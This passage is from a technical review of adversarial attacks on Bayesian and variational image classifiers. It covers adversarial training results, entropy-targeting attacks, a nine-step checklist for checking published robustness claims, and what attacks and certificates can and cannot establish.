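Adversarial training can make a variational network more robust, but it is hard to tell how much the random weights contribute. Liu and colleagues combined random weights with adversarial training in 2018. According to Feng and colleagues, Zimmermann showed a year later that much of the reported robustness disappeared when the attack averaged gradients over several draws of the weights. The remaining robustness may come entirely from adversarial training. Separating the effects would require comparing the network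 with an ordinary one that received the same adversarial training.

Arce and colleagues also tested their adversarially trained variational networks with a combined attack that uses 25 steps to change the predicted label and 25 to raise the entropy. On MNIST, this attack reduced accuracy less than the ordinary 50-step attack did. The best of these networks kept 87 percent accuracy instead of 70 percent, and the undefended network kept 53 percent instead of 6 percent, probably because raising the entropy moves some images back across the decision boundary. Feng and colleagues' combined attack is also called PGD+, but its second stage lowers the uncertainty, so the results are not comparable.

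A separate test by Arce and colleagues comes closer to testing the detection claim. They used attacks to raise the entropy of digit images and lower that of clothing images, then kept the half of the images with the lowest entropy. The networks trained on a mixture of attacks or on a learned attack had the highest accuracy at every attack strength. This suggests that adversarial training can also protect uncertainty estimates. However, the mixture included the main types of attack used in the evaluation, and they were testing their own defence.

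### A checklist for published claims

Most of these checks follow the recommendations of Feng and colleagues. They start with the ones that need the least computation.

1. **Identify the claim.** Note the predictor, the uncertainty measure, the norm and the radius, and whether the claim concerns stability, detection or averaging.
2. **Inspect the images.** Look at several clean, noisy and attacked examples, and confirm the clean accuracy.
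3. **Check the test mode.** Fix the normalisation layers, but leave dropout or weight sampling switched on. An image's uncertainty should not depend on the rest of its batch.
4. **Check the loss.** It should be close to zero for a confident, correct prediction.
5. **Check the gradients.** Count how many are exactly zero, and make sure that the attack differentiates the loss of the averaged prediction.
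6. **Strengthen the attack.** Add draws, steps and random restarts until accuracy stops falling. The step size should be well below the radius.
7. **Enlarge the radius.** Accuracy should eventually fall to chance or below. If it does not, attack a fixed-weight network drawn from the posterior, transfer the attacked images to the full model, and try AutoAttack.
8. **Attack the uncertainty.** Search for wrong labels with low uncertainty, and report how many attacks the detector catches and how many clean images it rejects. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) lists both rates among Carlini and Wagner's recommendations, along with tests on data sets other than MNIST.
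9. **Compare with an ordinary network.** Use the same architecture, training data, attack and radius. If the BNN had adversarial training, the ordinary network needs it too.

Several of these checks require a paper's code. Feng and colleagues could not re-examine two 2021 papers that reported robust variational networks, because neither paper's code was public.

### What an attack can settle

A single confident wrong label within the stated radius refutes the claim that wrong labels always come with raised uncertainty. An attack also gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. If the network still classifies 2.19 percent of the test images correctly under attack, its worst-case accuracy on the test set is at most 2.19 percent. The earlier figure of 97 percent was also an upper bound, but a very loose one.

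Even an elaborate attack gives no lower bound on robustness when it fails. Carlini and Wagner designed their first attack specifically for the dropout detector, which still caught 60 percent of the images that their next attack got past it.

Neither outcome tests the cancellation theorem for linear manifolds, because the theorem assumes unlimited width and an exact posterior, while the HMC network of Feng and colleagues had about 100,000 weights and an approximate posterior. Their results do, however, remove the main experimental evidence that the theorem explains how practical networks behave.

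An attack can contradict a certificate only if it stays within the certified radius. The certificates of Adams and colleagues for small MNIST networks cover changes of only about 0.015 per pixel, so a successful attack at 0.3 does not contradict them. If an attack succeeded within a certified radius, there would be an error in the proof or the code, or the certificate would cover a different predictor from the one under attack.
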